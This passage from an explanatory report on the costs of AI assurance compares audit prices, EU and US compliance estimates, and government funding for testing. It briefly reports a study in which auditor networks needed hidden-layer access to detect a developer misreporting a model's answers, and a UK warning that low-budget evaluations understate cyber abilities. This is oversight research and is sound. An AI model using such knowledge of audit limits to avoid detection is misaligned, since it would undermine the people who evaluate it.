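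US state laws tend toward the opposite division. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 impose duties only on model developers. Developers are best placed to do the shared work, but they usually don't have a clinic's patient records or know how its staff will use the model's answers.

Deployers often lack access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model, the number of queries they could make and their size. Data and computing mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had misreported the model's answer, and access to at least one hidden layer was crucial. A deployer could therefore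 check fairness through ordinary queries, but might need the developer or an auditor with deeper access to look for deception.

### Published budgets

Published estimates mostly cover audits and legal compliance, which are only part of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates prices for four levels of independent audit. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, cites the European Commission's figures for small companies under the AI Act. The table compares these with two US estimates that Rinehart discusses.

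| Source | Work | Unit charged | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Audit at level 1 | Audit | $300,000–600,000 |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audit at level 2 | Audit | About $1 million or more |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audit at level 3 or 4 | Year | Several million dollars |
| DIGITALEUROPE | EU rules for high-risk AI | System | Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year |
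| Rinehart | Proposed US reporting rule for advanced models | Company | About 333 hours a year |
| Rinehart | California privacy risk assessment | Business | 120 hours in the first year |

None of these estimates is calculated per parameter. The California figure also shows how small costs for deployers add up. At $56.40 an hour, the assessment costs each business $6,768, but if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million and 6.3 million hours. The US reporting rule would have taken 5,000 hours across all the companies it covered, though the comparison is loose because the California rule covers much more than AI.

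Official estimates of this kind are unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 government review that found one estimate too high by more than 12 million hours. He also asked three language models to estimate the reporting work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. Like the official estimates, these answers are not measurements, but their range illustrates the uncertainty.

Percentages can mislead because they depend on the size of the project. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07–1.34% of total investment for general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project, but a negligible share of a frontier developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Company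 spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. A $5 million audit would be 0.05% of that, and the $706 million in the illustration would be about 7%.

The audit prices are far below what the illustrated tests would cost. At $5 per test, the whole budget of a level 1 audit would pay for 60,000 to 120,000 tests, enough to support two to four claims of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. The illustration calls for 33 million tests per release. Auditors spend much of their time reviewing documents, security and decisions, so an audit can be valuable without supporting such claims, but its price is a poor estimate of the cost of testing them.

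Demand for audits may grow, since a bill introduced in the House would require independent audits of large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Brundage's institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Brundage and colleagues expect that automation and spreading costs over repeated audits could lower prices.

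Governments also pay for some of the shared work. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is close to the illustration's $166 million for testing one release, though the institute examines models from several companies and also does research. In July the institute warned that cheaper evaluations can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer that cuts the cost of each test by giving the model less computing power may therefore miss the hazard it is testing for.
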